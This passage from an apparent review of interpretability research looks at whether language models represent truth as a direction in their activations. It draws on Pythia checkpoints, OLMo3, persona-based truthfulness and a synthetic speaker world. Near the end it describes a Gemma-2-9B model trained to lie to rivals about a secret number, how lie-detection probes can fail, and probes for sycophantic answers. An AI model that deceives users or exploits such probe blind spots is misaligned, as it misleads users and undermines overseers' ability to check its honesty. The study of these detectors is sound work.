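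The Pythia-6.9B results come from copies of the model saved during training. The table shows how often the model completed a fact correctly, and how accurately a probe trained on labelled examples classified the preceding context as true or false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly (per cent) | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55 | 0.67 |
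| 40,000 | 73 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88 | 0.83 |

Here, memorisation and the truth signal largely grew together, without the abrupt second stage. Ravfogel and colleagues also found that the signal in Pythia built up over many layers, and they found no evidence that rescaling created it. The small model therefore shows one way a truth direction can arise, but probably not how it arises in large models.

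A truth direction may not form steadily either. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, showed OLMo3 models obvious truths and falsehoods, then tested them on misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Performance repeatedly rose and collapsed during training, as if the models were switching between what is true and what sounds true. These tests used the models' outputs, so they do not show whether a direction in the activations also switches. Still, a clustering result from one copy of a model saved during training may not hold for the next.

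### Truthful and untruthful speakers

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that models learn types of speaker. Reliable sources share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model that recognises these features can predict what such a source would write, even on a subject it has not seen that source write about.

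Joshi and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA with Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions. They used labelled examples to train a probe that predicted, from the activations for a question alone, whether the model's answer would be truthful. Its f-score was about 0.65, which is better than guessing. The answer did not exist yet, so the probe must have used something about the question, possibly its style or a false assumption in it.

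Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca further on truthful answers, which raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39 to 74 per cent. Training on untruthful answers instead lowered it to 10 per cent, and the same amount of training on ordinary trivia did not raise it. The model seems to have learned a general way of answering. However, as they point out, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so part of the improvement may come from learning to say "no". On a different set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the share only from 54 to 59 per cent.

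They then built an artificial world in which speakers write equations using invented operators. Each operator has a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. In the first version, two speakers are mostly right about every operator and two are mostly wrong. In the second, each speaker is right about different operators, so no group of speakers is truthful in general. Probes for truthfulness transferred better to new operators in the first version. The model also consistently extended a speaker's tendency to be right or wrong to operators that speaker had never used in training, but only in the first version.

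Labelled probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the same activation, whichever speaker was writing. They recovered the true answer with 92 to 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 45 to 48 per cent for the answer to an unrelated operation. The small model apparently calculated both answers and then selected the one that fit the speaker. If large models do the same, their activations could contain both the facts and a speaker's view, and clustering would find whichever was more salient.

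### Truth or the reliability of a source

The two accounts overlap, and Ravfogel and colleagues present theirs as a simple way to make the speaker account measurable. But their small model has no speaker's style to use, so it can only compare each claim with memorised facts. If large models learn to make this comparison, their clusters should differ from clusters based on a speaker's style.

| Statement | Group if the model compares claims with memorised facts | Group if the model recognises a speaker's style |
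|---|---|---|
| True, written like a conspiracy website | True | False |
| False, written like an encyclopedia | False | True |
| False, but repeated in most of the training text | True | Depends on the style |
| About something the model never learned | No clear group | Depends on the style |

Ravfogel and colleagues define truth in their artificial texts as the attribute that most often follows a subject, and the third row is based on that definition. Clusters formed this way would reflect what most of the training text says, including its common errors.

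Style alone cannot explain why true statements like "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" separate from false ones written to the same template. This favours the explanation that models compare statements with memorised facts. But Joshi and colleagues allow that models may recognise reliable speakers partly by the facts they state, in which case the speaker account could still explain the result. They also acknowledge that the features behind a truthful type might be superficial.

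On either account, a model predicts text better by tracking how reliable the whole passage is. In each of Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial texts, both statements come from the same kind of passage, so the truth of a statement and the reliability of its source almost always coincide. *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how misleading such an overlap can be in a related case, using a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to tell an ally the truth about a secret number and to lie to a rival. With an ally, the truth and the expected answer are always the same. A probe trained only on those conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth with rivals, while one trained on both kinds had an AUROC of 1. To tell truth from reliability, a researcher could put true statements after a series of false ones and false statements after a series of true ones. Clusters based on the source's reliability would put these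 statements in the wrong groups.

Later training also changes the groups. In the base version of Llama's 70-billion-parameter model, Ying and colleagues' probes for ordinary truths detected false answers given to please a user with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat version, which was trained further as an assistant, the AUROC fell to 0.62. Both accounts concern how models learn from ordinary text, so neither predicts this change.
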